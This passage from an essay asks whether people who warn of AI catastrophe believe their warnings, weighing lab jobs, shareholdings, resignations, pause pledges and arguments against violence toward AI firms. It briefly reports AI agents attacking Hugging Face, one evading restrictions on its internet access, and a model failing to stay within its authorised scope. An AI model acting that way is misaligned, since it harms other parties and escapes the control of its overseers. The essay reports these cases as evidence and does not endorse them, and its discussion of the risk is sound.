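All four reasons are versions of the claim that joining makes catastrophe less likely. Economists and effective altruists would call this a claim about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person acts and what happens if she doesn't.

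Suppose a recruit to a safety team adds 3 tiny units of AI catastrophe risk by helping the company make better products, and removes 5 through her research. These numbers are invented. If she turns down the job, the company will hire someone who adds 3 but removes only 1. Risk falls by 2 units if she takes the job and rises by 2 if her replacement does, so her joining leaves it 4 units lower than it would otherwise be. If the company would have left the post empty, her joining lowers it by 2.

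Now suppose that she is no better than her replacement, and also removes only 1.

| Recruit | Effect of joining if a replacement would take the post | Effect of joining if the post would stay empty |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 3, removes 5 | −4 | −2 |
| Adds 3, removes 1 | 0 | +2 |

The bottom row shows the limits of "if not me, someone else". If the company would certainly fill a harmful job anyway, an ordinary recruit who takes it does no harm at best. If there is a 75% chance that the company would fill the post without her, joining adds half a unit of risk on average (2 − 0.75 × 2). She can claim to do good only if she is better at reducing risk than whoever would have taken her place.

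80,000 Hours gives another reason to think replaceability is a poor excuse. A company that offers someone a job probably expects her to do it better than the next candidate, and in harmful work a better employee does more harm. If an engineer would do 4 units of harm and her replacement would do 3, she makes things worse by taking the job, even if the company would certainly have filled it without her. High salaries and quick hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, so some jobs might otherwise stay empty. The candidate she displaces will also take a job elsewhere, perhaps at a rival.

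The charity adds that, under common-sense morality, people should not do harmful work themselves even when others will do it anyway. Most people would think badly of a chemist who made nerve gas for a dictator, even if another chemist would otherwise have made it. A worried person can therefore accept that someone else will take the job and still refuse it.

#### Why equally worried people take different jobs

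The arithmetic also leaves out what the recruit would do instead. Suppose Ana could remove 5 units of risk, after subtracting any she adds, by working at an AI company, and 4 by working at a government institute. Ben could remove 4 at the company and 1 at the institute. Ana is better at both jobs, but together they remove 8 units if she joins the institute and Ben joins the company, and only 6 if they swap. Ben has a comparative advantage in the company job because he gives up only 1 unit to take it, while Ana would give up 4.

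Ben and Ana hold the same belief and want the same thing, but a critic who saw Ben collecting an AI company's salary and Ana turning one down might conclude that only Ana believed the warnings. Similarly, when Carlsmith moved to Anthropic, his main doubt was whether he could do more good elsewhere, and he worried less about the ethics of working there.

#### Which jobs the argument covers

80,000 Hours sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated", but it advises worried people to avoid the great majority of jobs at these companies unless they trust the company's leaders a great deal. It thinks these jobs, including marketing, fundraising and human resources as well as research on more powerful models, mainly speed up progress towards dangerous systems. It looks more favourably on alignment research, and on information security, such as preventing model theft, which it thinks is worthwhile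 even at a company that behaves badly.

Coxon worked on pretraining, and 80,000 Hours thinks that training ever larger models on more data probably does the most to bring dangerous systems closer. By this standard, his three years at OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to defend than Hubinger's job is.

One adviser quoted anonymously by 80,000 Hours defended even this kind of work as training for a later career in safety. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more would increase the total by 1/6,000, while a skilled newcomer could matter a lot in the much smaller field of safety. The argument is reasonable, but anyone could use it, including people who never switch to safety. The charity is wary of it because people can use it to justify unethical conduct.

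Even for jobs with "safety" in their title, the effect on risk is hard to estimate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers generally regard it as an alignment technique, but 80,000 Hours notes that it arguably sped up the whole field by making models more useful. The charity guesses that much alignment research reduces risk overall, but says that people disagree sharply about which research does. If experts still disagree about a well-known technique after years of use, a recruit can't know that she will remove 5 units of risk rather than 1.

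### Sincere fear and biased reasons

A recruit judging whether her joining would make catastrophe less likely will earn far more if she decides that it would. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when the conclusion a person wants influences how she weighs the evidence. An engineer may sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone and also sincerely believe that her presence makes this less likely, even though her salary strongly influenced the second belief. Her testimony about the danger is still valuable, but other people should check her reasons for staying.

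Soares and Yudkowsky write that a researcher who expects OpenAI, or failing that Google, to destroy the world with or without his help can at least have a six- or seven-figure salary, interesting toys and the respect of important people. If humanity survives, he may also share in the winners' power. They say that cynics make too much of these incentives, though some people at the companies openly give them as their reason for working there.

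Soares and Yudkowsky put more weight on habits of mind. Experts can get used to terrible risks, as anaesthetists did. For over two decades their patients' death rate stayed at roughly 1 to 10 in every 10,000 cases, which seemed low next to the dangers of surgery. In the 1980s a simple set of monitoring standards cut it by a factor of a hundred. Founders of new companies also tend to be optimists. Soares and Yudkowsky suspect that some executives say AI could end the world without ever imagining their own friends and children dead. Before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman joked that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies". They hear no grief or horror in the remark, and doubt that anyone who had taken in its meaning would make it.

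This is a guess about other people's minds, as they admit, and people joke about things that frighten them. It also fits some insiders much better than others. Carlsmith wrote that part of him was excited to start at Anthropic while another part felt heavier, because he didn't think humanity was ready for this work. Soares and Yudkowsky say that the people who really understood the threat did not start AI companies. That may be true of founders, but applying it to every employee would be circular, because it would treat a job at Anthropic as proof that someone has failed to understand.

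#### Money

Share ownership is the most obvious source of bias. An employee who owns shares loses money when her advice costs the company money, and she could lose a fortune if the company dropped out of the AI race. Carlsmith chose, for the time being, to accept shares in Anthropic. He acknowledged the conflict of interest and said his reasons included charity but also security, freedom in his later career, and perhaps raising children. He promised to keep reconsidering and to give up the shares if he decided he should.

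An Anthropic employee said publicly that his shares hardly affected his judgement, and that he couldn't recall thinking about their value when he argued for commercially costly measures. A reader replied that people often don't notice what influences them. That is correct, and introspection can't rebut it. The employee agreed that outsiders needn't believe him, and thought his friendships, status and secure job biased him more than his shares did.

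Some employees reduce the conflict by giving shares away. One made a legally binding pledge to give half of his shares to charity, the most that Anthropic would match. He says Anthropic matches its earliest employees' donations three to one, up to half of their shares, and later employees' donations one to one, up to a quarter. Such a donor can't spend the pledged money on himself, but he still has a reason to want the company to be worth more, because the causes he supports would then receive more.

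Advisers can have conflicts of interest too. 80,000 Hours discloses that its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This is relevant to readers weighing the advice that "it's complicated", though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

#### Lending a good name

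Critics also argue that safety staff make their employers look more responsible than they are. Some have complained that 80,000 Hours' job board listed safety jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic as a way to help the world, which hid the companies' past behaviour from applicants. In the example, a respected recruit may add a unit or two of risk that she never counts, because politicians and other researchers worry less when they see that she works there.

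Carlsmith took this objection seriously and tried to limit the damage by saying exactly how much he endorsed. He was more worried about AI escaping human control than he thought the typical Anthropic employee was, and suspected he would push harder for regulation. He had also agreed with Anthropic that he could publish his general views about AI without approval. If he couldn't write what he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

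### Distinguishing bad faith from bias

An AI company may employ people who don't believe their own warnings, people whose salaries have biased their reasons for working there, and people whose reasons are sound. They may all do the same work, but they would probably behave differently in certain situations.

| Situation | She doesn't believe the warning | She believes it, but her reasons for staying are biased | She believes it, and her reasons are sound |
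|---|---|---|---|
| She talks to close friends | Plays down the danger | Says it is real | Says it is real |
| Her employer moves her from safety to product work | Accepts | Finds a new reason to accept | Refuses, or leaves |
| A condition she named for leaving comes about | Ignores it | Changes the condition | Leaves |
| Parliament considers a law that would bind all AI companies | Opposes it | Favours a law, but never this one | Supports it, or proposes amendments she would accept |

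Only the first situation clearly separates insincerity from bias, and outsiders seldom witness it. Coxon says he did. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press, and that he hears "the same people express fear privately". He is only one witness, and he is arguing for a position. But if he is right, the companies' leaders understate their fears in public, whereas the charge of insincerity predicts that they exaggerate them.

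80,000 Hours has heard of companies that suggested other roles to people who had applied for jobs reducing catastrophic risk. It advises employees to notice if their work changes, to keep friends whose incomes don't depend on the company, and to arrange their finances so that they can afford to quit. An employee who has done none of this may be sincere, but she has made it harder for herself to change her mind.

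We can also check whether a person's justification fits the rest of their conduct. OpenAI has argued that developing AI quickly and releasing it in stages is safer because society gets time to adapt. A related argument is that if researchers wait while computing power keeps growing, progress could later come in a sudden and dangerous jump. Someone who believed this would hardly want the world's supply of computing power to grow faster, but Altman pursued huge new investments in it. 80,000 Hours concludes that this casts doubt on Altman's sincerity without refuting the argument. These investments are better evidence about his sincerity than his salary or his job, because they conflict with the argument he relied on.

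### Resignations

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed, or risk losing their vested shares. Kokotajlo, who left that spring, refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares that by his account made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI dropped the practice and said it would not take back anyone's vested shares.

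His choice is unusually informative because leaving and keeping quiet would have cost him nothing. He was prepared to give up most of what he owned for the freedom to warn people, and he couldn't have known that he would get to keep it. Apart from sincere fear, the only likely reason seems to be stubborn principle, and a man who is stubborn about being free to criticise a company probably has a criticism he believes.

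Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligence, resigned in the same month. Fortune (2024) reported that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time before reaching a breaking point, and that he complained the company had neglected safety for "shiny products". OpenAI had publicly promised his team 20% of its computing power, which the team reportedly did not get. Leike then went to Anthropic to do similar work. He had concluded that his reasons for working at an AI company no longer applied to OpenAI, not that worried people should avoid AI companies altogether. A person with sound reasons would be expected to act this way, although Leike also moved from one very well-paid job to another.

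Coxon gave up more than Leike did, since he left the industry and forfeited his unvested Anthropic shares. According to Mills, he still owns shares in OpenAI, which weakens the suggestion that he sacrificed everything. But owning them hardly suggests that his warning was self-serving, because he called for a temporary ban on improving models' abilities, which would presumably lower the value of those shares.

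His resignation is good evidence that he believes in the danger, but much weaker evidence about Anthropic, because he said he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead. He feared that it would have to, because he thought any company under pressure to race eventually does. He had joined partly because of Anthropic's reputation for caution, and he conceded that his departure alone would not slow anyone down. He and Hubinger seem to disagree mainly about whether a worried person can do more good inside an AI company than outside one. Both could be sincere, and each could be right about his own case, even though at most one can be right in general.

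### Joining for oversight

The day after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, announced a move in the other direction. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. He also observes meetings of the company's own board, without a vote. Goedecke mentions that Christiano had "joined OpenAI", but he did not join its staff.

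In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He says these figures communicate his beliefs and are not the output of a model. He thinks that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that he could help if OpenAI "rises to the occasion".

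Christiano relies almost entirely on one of the four reasons, the influence of insiders. The main objection to working at an AI company doesn't apply to his post, because an overseer doesn't train models. The worry about lending a company one's good name applies to him more than to most, though. The Foundation praised him in its announcement as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and OpenAI can point to his presence when critics call it reckless. Christiano seems to have foreseen this. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked people to judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

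Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on learning from human feedback. People still disagree about that technique's overall effect on risk, so he is as well placed as anyone to know that good intentions don't guarantee a good result. His new role offers a clear test, because if OpenAI does not respond adequately to the risks and the committee can't make it do so, his stated reason for being there will no longer hold.

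### Letters, promises and pauses

Signing an open letter is easy, and an employee's signature means most when the letter asks for something her employer would strongly oppose. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. They were asking governments to ban their employers' main project. Carlsmith had not signed, saying he wanted to think about how much public support a safe technology should need. This could be a sincere reservation or the sort of objection that a biased employee finds to every proposal. His reservation is more believable because he had already endorsed, in his own words, a global prohibition of the right kind.

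Anthropic also promised in 2023 to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and 80,000 Hours thinks this policy influenced similar ones at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The policy was important evidence for the view that careful people should lead. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

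The new position is consistent with fearing AI catastrophe. If a less careful company would take the lead, pausing alone might make things worse, and Anthropic's staff have long said so. But Anthropic also had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. It was unlikely to have to keep the promise then, and it withdrew it when that became more likely. Three months before the change, Carlsmith wrote that he was wary of any case for Anthropic that relied on the company accepting crippling commercial costs, and that he wished he were more confident it would drop out of the race if that became the right thing to do.

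Conditions for pausing are also hard for outsiders to check. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, said he would not tie a pause to a particular level of ability. He would stop if there were clear signs that a powerful system was malign. In uncertain cases he would ask whether a pause could achieve something, such as prompting regulation, or whether people would just laugh and carry on racing. That is a sensible way to decide, but an observer could never show that the time to pause had passed.

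OpenAI has paused work several times, and actual pauses are better evidence than promises. After its own agents attacked Hugging Face, it stopped one kind of training for two weeks in August 2026, Axios reported, and delayed its largest planned run of that kind. In September an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters later reported that it had shelved a model due for release in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

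These pauses must have cost a lot of money, and a company that thought the dangers were a marketing story would have been slower to pause. But the pauses are weak evidence that the company's leaders expect extinction. A company whose software has broken into another firm faces lawsuits, official investigations and lost customers, and would have reason to stop and fix the problem even if nobody there had considered the risk of extinction.

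The people Stanciuc describes as trapped believe they can't stop alone, because whoever worries least would take the lead. OpenAI stopped some of its most important work for weeks and remained one of the leading companies, which is some evidence against this. A pause of a year might be different, but employees who say any delay would be futile have to explain why OpenAI kept its position after this one.

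Amodei moved some way towards that view in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published four days after Coxon resigned. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Altman agreed about pacing and promised to match that commitment, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right".

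The essay is hard to reconcile with the idea that the three men would race whatever the others did. It doesn't yet show that they will slow down, since coordinating the pace depends on everyone and is easy to endorse. Whether they admit the evaluators is a better test, because each company can do that alone and outsiders can find out whether it has. If the evaluators are admitted and can publish what they see, safety researchers will also have less need to join a company to study its best models.

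## Why do people who expect catastrophe not take extreme measures?

People outside AI companies who expect catastrophe can't pause a training run or let in an evaluator, as a company can, and critics ask why they don't do something drastic instead. After Coxon's resignation, some said that a sincere person would attack data centres (the buildings where companies train and run their models) rather than just post online.

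Some critics argue that people who warn of AI catastrophe would resort to violence if they believed their own warnings. This argument depends on three assumptions: that violence would make a catastrophe less likely, that stakes this high override the usual moral rules against violence, and that people who sincerely believe such things usually act on them. If any of these is false, it is not surprising that someone who expects catastrophe remains peaceful.

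### The attacks of 2026

A few people have turned to violence over AI. On 6 April 2026 somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep. The attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson had publicly supported a data centre in his district. Four days later Daniel Moreno-Gama allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters with people inside. He has pleaded not guilty to charges including two counts of attempted murder.

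Nobody died in either attack. McCabe (2026) examined both in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He found no link between the attackers and no organisation directing them, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026). Wilkins (2026) reported in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* that protesters vandalised an AI laboratory in September and left graffiti urging people to "burn the data centers".

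Of the two April attacks, only the one on Altman's home is known to be connected with fear of extinction. Moreno-Gama had written online that AI would wipe out humanity and had joined the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that he posted 34 messages there in about two years, that a moderator warned him over one of them, and that PauseAI says he had no other involvement. In Indianapolis, residents opposed the data centre because of its water use, electricity use and pollution.

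Moreno-Gama was carrying a document that called for the murder of AI executives and investors. Exame reports that it also presented his own attack as a demonstration of commitment. If he wrote the document, he had accepted the critics' idea that believers prove their sincerity through violence.

### Would violence lower the risk?

Yudkowsky answered the charge at length after the attack on Altman's home, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He mainly argues that unlawful violence could not stop AI, because many companies in several countries are trying to build more capable systems. If one of them closed, the others would buy its chips, and its researchers would find new jobs. If the head of Google DeepMind decided to shut it down, Google would replace him. A superintelligence built in Iceland would be just as dangerous to somebody in California as one built next door.

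Campaigners on other issues can make progress in small steps. Preventing one coal-fired power station makes the world slightly less warm, even if every other station stays open. Yudkowsky thinks stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, because everyone would still die, only slightly later.

Some of his readers thought he overstated this. Delay could be worth something if researchers used the time well, and one reader pointed out that "individual violence doesn't help at all" is a stronger claim than "it helps less than peaceful action". Critics say that anyone certain of doom should try any act with some chance of success, but an act can also make things worse. Suppose someone gives an international treaty a 10% chance of preventing catastrophe, and an attack a one in 10,000 chance of frightening the industry into stopping for good. If the attack lowered the treaty's chances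 to 9.9%, it would do ten times as much harm as good. These numbers are invented, but anyone who recommends violence has to count both effects.

The evidence on public support is less decisive than Yudkowsky suggests. He writes that nonviolent movements achieve their aims more often, especially in countries with working police forces, but he gives no figures. A reader who had reviewed the research cited a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues, which covered experiments where people read news articles about protests. Articles about nonviolent protest raised support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person to roughly the 60th percentile. Articles about violent protest lowered it by 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Another reader objected that such experiments don't measure how violence can intimidate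 people, and that researchers may be reluctant to publish results that favour violence.

These experiments suggest that campaigners who use violence win less support than they could have won peacefully. They don't show that violence always repels people, and Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, was alarmed to find Instagram users cheering the attack on Altman. But such approval doesn't bring a treaty closer, because a treaty needs governments that distrust each other to agree on limits, and an attack in San Francisco gives Beijing no reason to accept them.

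Politicians also have peaceful options. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes to agree a global "compact" on AI when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, according to Gulf News' *AI-assisted hackers target Canadian government, compromising data*.

After the April attack on Sam Altman's home, much of the argument was about the warnings rather than the danger. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* (2026) reported that Altman accepted that anxiety about AI was justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argued that apocalyptic talk makes people more willing to take extreme action, whether or not the speaker means it. People who warn of AI catastrophe are therefore told both that their peacefulness shows they don't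 believe their own warnings and that those warnings drive believers to violence. The two complaints usually come from different critics, but a critic who makes both has to explain why so few of the people who talk this way every day have attacked anybody.

### Do the stakes override moral limits?

A surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting his organs. If she refuses, nobody concludes that she doubts the five will die. She thinks killing him is wrong even though it would save more lives. Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone can refuse to kill for the same reason, so the refusal doesn't show how likely they think catastrophe is.

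Mowshowitz thinks AI will probably kill all humans, and that political violence would be immoral even if it worked. He complains that critics treat the argument "it wouldn't work" as a confession that the speaker would use violence if it did. He says people stress the practical argument because nearly everyone already accepts the moral one.

The critics' suspicion has some basis, because someone who objects to violence only because it fails could lose that objection if the facts changed. One of Yudkowsky's readers was uneasy for this reason about long explanations of why terrorism doesn't work. When people on Twitter raised the point with Yudkowsky, he denied that he would favour terrorism if it were practical, and linked to his older essay arguing that among humans the ends do not justify the means.

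People who judge acts only by their results can also have a firm rule against violence. Throughout history, many people have been sure they were fighting to save their country or the world. nablatheta argues in *Terrorism is bad actually* that some of them were right, but that if all of them had turned to violence, the social contract would have collapsed and left everyone worse off. Someone who decides her own cause is the exception is reasoning as most of the others did, and should expect to be wrong about as often.

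Someone who warns of AI catastrophe should doubt her own reasoning for violence even more if her p(doom) is in the usual range. If she puts catastrophe at 25%, she must think that anyone who killed an AI executive to prevent it would probably have killed him when no catastrophe was coming. Yudkowsky can't give this reply because his estimate is above 95%. He has to rely on the other arguments, that violence would fail and that it is wrong.

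### Force by states

Critics often say that Yudkowsky has already called for violence. In a March 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he wrote that countries should agree to stop training the most powerful AI systems and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". People have since turned this into a call to bomb data centres, a phrase he says he never used.

He accepts that his proposal involves force. Under the draft treaty published by his organisation, governments would collect the specialised chips used for large AI systems in a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. If a country built a secret data centre, the others would first demand that it shut the site down, and would destroy it with conventional weapons only if diplomacy failed. He compares this with taxation. A state may ultimately use force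 against people who refuse to pay, but everyone knows the rule and can avoid the force by obeying it, whereas people have no such way to avoid an attacker who chooses his own targets.

Yudkowsky says he put the proposal for an enforced treaty so bluntly because governments start wars by misjudging what others will do. On one view of 1939, Hitler invaded Poland partly because he took polite British warnings as a sign that Britain wouldn't fight. Shapira defends the proposal by saying that such a treaty involves no violence unless somebody breaks it.

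Some of the objections are reasonable. Readers pointed out that states can be capricious too, and that rebels have sometimes respected the law better than their rulers. Yudkowsky once imagined, off the cuff, a treaty whose members would use nuclear weapons to enforce it, though he later withdrew the remark and apologised. A strike on a country such as North Korea, which he says has around 50 nuclear bombs, could go terribly wrong, though he doubts that North Korea would retaliate with them. These are reasons to reject the policy, but they don't show that he lacks conviction, since he recommends a dangerous and unpopular step that could work everywhere and rejects private attacks that could not.

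### Do sincere believers usually turn violent?

Most people with grave beliefs never attack anyone. In a 2022 poll that Abrams cites, nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. Millions of Americans think that abortion kills children, but very few have ever harmed a doctor. McCabe notes that antinuclear campaigners in the Cold War destroyed some property but were mostly peaceful. Yudkowsky adds that in 1945 some people feared the spread of nuclear weapons would end in nuclear war. They worked for decades on agreements to limit the weapons, and didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove they were sincere.

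A speaker's peacefulness is weak evidence that he is insincere, because sincere believers are almost as likely to be peaceful as insincere speakers are. Suppose that one in 10,000 sincere believers would commit an attack, and no insincere speakers would. A listener who is 80% confident that a speaker is sincere should lower her confidence to 79.998% when she learns that he has never attacked anybody. If one in a hundred sincere believers would commit an attack, she should lower it to 79.8%.

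Movements do sometimes turn violent, and McCabe thinks the danger grows when members conclude that peaceful politics cannot succeed. In South Africa, police shot protesters at Sharpeville in 1960 and the government banned the African National Congress, whose members formed an armed wing the next year. After the attack on Altman's home, PauseAI similarly warned that people with legitimate fears and no peaceful outlet are more likely to act alone. A critic who tells worried people that only violence would be serious encourages them to give up on peaceful politics.

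Yudkowsky noticed some AI enthusiasts deliberately taunting people worried about AI for not being violent. He told his younger readers that nobody taunts an opponent into doing something that would help the opponent. He also said that other enthusiasts had objected to the taunts.

### Why concern and effort don't match

Someone can be terrified of AI and still conclude that joining a protest would make no difference to whether she survives. A treaty would protect everyone, including people who did nothing to bring it about, and one more signature or marcher will almost certainly not decide whether it passes. This collective-action problem, as economists call it, helps explain why people who fear the end of the world may respond only with peaceful campaigning, which can seem too feeble.

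As with the £10,000 donation in the earlier example, the excuse is much weaker for someone who cares about everybody. If a year of full-time campaigning had the same one in a hundred million chance of preventing human extinction, it would save 80 of the world's eight billion lives on average, far more than most people save in a career. Anyone who says she fears for all of humanity should find that hard to ignore. But she could believe it and still not act, just as most people who could afford to protect a child from malaria don't, though they know that malaria kills children.

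Individual efforts also occasionally matter more than expected. When supporters of a proposed American ban on new data centres asked Yudkowsky's opinion, he replied that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from another country. They later added a rule against exporting AI chips to countries without similar regulations. He was amazed that his words had plausibly made a difference. Most campaigners are less well known than he is, but few have tried to speak to the people who draft bills.

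### The costly things that are lawful

People who expect catastrophe can give up money, time, comfort and sometimes their liberty without hurting anyone. Critics would do better to ask which of them do this than to demand violence.

Some people who expect catastrophe do take extreme measures. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi wanted DeepMind to promise to stop releasing its most advanced models if other companies stopped too, a demand that took account of the collective-action problem. Neither company stopped. But a hunger striker accepts pain and some danger for his belief, and unlike an attacker he puts only himself at risk. One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that unlawful violence also signals sincere belief, but that signal is much less clear,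 because the public can just as easily conclude that the attacker and the people who share his fears are deranged.

Some people who worry about AI protest regularly outside OpenAI's headquarters, according to the Los Angeles Times. PauseAI's members organise petitions and public education. Some people work on the problem full time, which Coxon's critics tend to forget when they say that worried people only post. Several of the people whose savings choices were discussed earlier give money to safety work or recommend doing so. Leaving a well-paid job at an AI company is another lawful sacrifice.

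The critic's best evidence is that people with smaller fears risk arrest. *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) describes Americans all over the country risking their freedom to oppose data centres in their communities, and *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports arrests at public meetings. A critic can ask why more of those who expect human extinction don't take similar risks.

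Part of the answer is that if residents block a data centre and the company builds it in the next state, the residents have still kept it out of their neighbourhood, but someone who fears extinction has gained almost nothing. That explains why she might stay away from a planning meeting. It doesn't explain why she has never written to a legislator about a treaty, given any money to people working for one, or joined a lawful march. If she tells audiences that everyone's life is at stake and has the time and money to do these things, critics can fairly ask why she has done none of them.

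## Do audiences believe warners more when they act on their warnings?

Someone who marches for a treaty or gives up shares in an AI company may hope that doing so will make people take her warning more seriously. Psychologists have good evidence that audiences take warnings more seriously when the warner acts on them, but almost all of it comes from studies of other subjects, mainly climate change.

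An act is a costly signal of a belief if someone who did not hold the belief would be unlikely to do it. In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich used a related idea to explain how beliefs spread. A learner who believes everything she hears is easy to exploit, because a speaker loses very little by lying. She does better to trust people who bear the consequences of what they say, and Henrich called the acts that earn this trust credibility-enhancing displays. In his best-known example, a man who says a wild mushroom is safe may be mistaken or lying, but if he eats it himself, he almost certainly believes what he said. The theory grew out of the study of religious practices, according to the MIT Sloan School of Management.

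A display of belief doesn't have to hurt the believer. A man who knows a mushroom is safe loses nothing by eating it. Nate Soares's decision not to pay into a pension is a similar display, since by his own estimate he gives up almost nothing, while anyone who expected to reach seventy would give up a lot. A hunger strike, by contrast, hurts the striker whatever he believes, and is worth it to him only if he cares a great deal about the cause.

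### Solar panels in Connecticut

From 2012 to 2015, Connecticut ran a campaign to get households to install solar panels. Each town had a volunteer ambassador who encouraged neighbours to sign up, though most ambassadors did not install panels through the scheme themselves. *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*, by Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, covers 56 towns with 1.4 million residents in total. Ambassadors who installed panels recruited 38% more households than those who did not, according to a near-final draft of the paper, which Nature published in 2018. After adjustment for the type and timing of each campaign, the difference was about 19 installations per town, with a plausible range of 4 to 34.

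Ambassadors who bought panels may simply have been keener, or may have lived in towns with better installers. Kraft-Todd and colleagues therefore used the fact that some ambassadors could not install panels because their roofs were too shaded or faced the wrong way, which has nothing to do with enthusiasm. When they counted only the differences that came from the ambassadors' roofs, they still found an effect of about 27 installations per town. The method could mislead if ambassadors with sunny roofs tended to live in towns with many sunny roofs, but the original result held when they adjusted for the number of suitable homes.

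They also ran three online experiments. In one, 200 people read an appeal from an ambassador who either had or had not installed panels, then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to install them. The average rating was 5.06 when the ambassador had installed panels and 3.97 when he had not, a difference of three-quarters of a standard deviation.

Another experiment, with 399 people, suggests that conduct matters largely as evidence of what the speaker believes. Participants also read that they had overheard the ambassador talking in confidence. The average rating was 5.20 if he privately praised solar panels and 2.40 if he privately dismissed them. Whether he had installed panels made much less difference than before (4.00 if he had, 3.60 if he had not). An ambassador who had no panels but privately believed in them was far more persuasive (4.89) than one who had panels but privately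 thought them useless (2.46).

Listeners seem to use a speaker's conduct mainly to guess what the speaker really thinks, and to rely on it less when they have better evidence. If that is also true of warnings about AI, Coxon's report that senior people at the companies express fear in private could persuade the public more than anything those people do with their money, provided the public believes Coxon.

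The effect is probably smaller for most subjects than for solar panels. Kraft-Todd and colleagues tested it with 1,206 people and four less common habits: wearing a mask when ill, replacing a lawn with greener ground cover, buying carbon offsets for flights and buying only second-hand goods. An organiser who did what he recommended was again more persuasive, but only by about a third of a standard deviation.

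### Climate researchers and their energy bills

During a talk on energy use, an audience member asked the psychologist Shahzeen Attari whether she had flown to the conference, a question much like the one Bloom asked the professor about his pension. Attari told Grist that the question led her to study how hypocrisy affects climate experts and their audiences.

In a 2016 study, a climate researcher who advised people to fly less and save energy at home lost most of his credibility if he was described as using a lot of energy himself. Buying carbon offsets reduced the loss of trust but did not eliminate it, according to Inverse's *There Are Two Kinds of Climate Change Hypocrisy That Need to Stop*. Similarly, an AI company employee who gives away half of his shares may not satisfy his critics.

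The same team repeated and extended the work with 3,646 American adults in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019). Each participant read about a talk in which a leading researcher recommended personal changes and one of six public policies, such as a carbon tax. When taking questions, he said that his home was either modest and efficient or large with a high energy bill. On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, he averaged 0.51 with the efficient home and 0.07 with the large one.

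Part of that gap comes from how they measured credibility. One of the scale's six statements was that the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice, which was plainly false of the wasteful researcher. If everybody moved from "agree" to "disagree" on that statement alone, the score would fall by about 0.17, more than a third of the gap. The other statements concerned his sincerity, his authority on climate science and the quality of his advice, so the rest of the gap is a real loss of trust.

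Participants who learned about the researcher's energy bill thought much less of him but only slightly less of the policies he advocated, such as a carbon tax. Support fell by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for five of the policies, and by an insignificant 0.07 for renewable energy, which people already liked. Participants reacted roughly as Govier and Aikin would want them to.

Attari and colleagues also found, in a survey of 1,772 people, that a researcher who used to fly all over the world but had cut back or stopped was about as credible as one who had always flown little. Audiences seemed to judge him by what he was doing now. If they treat AI researchers the same way, a person who has left the industry would not lose much credibility for having worked in it.

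Most warnings about AI differ from these experiments, in which the imaginary researcher broke his own advice. People who warn of AI catastrophe seldom advise anyone about pensions or children, so an audience may see less inconsistency in their savings than participants saw in the researcher's energy bill.

### The double bind

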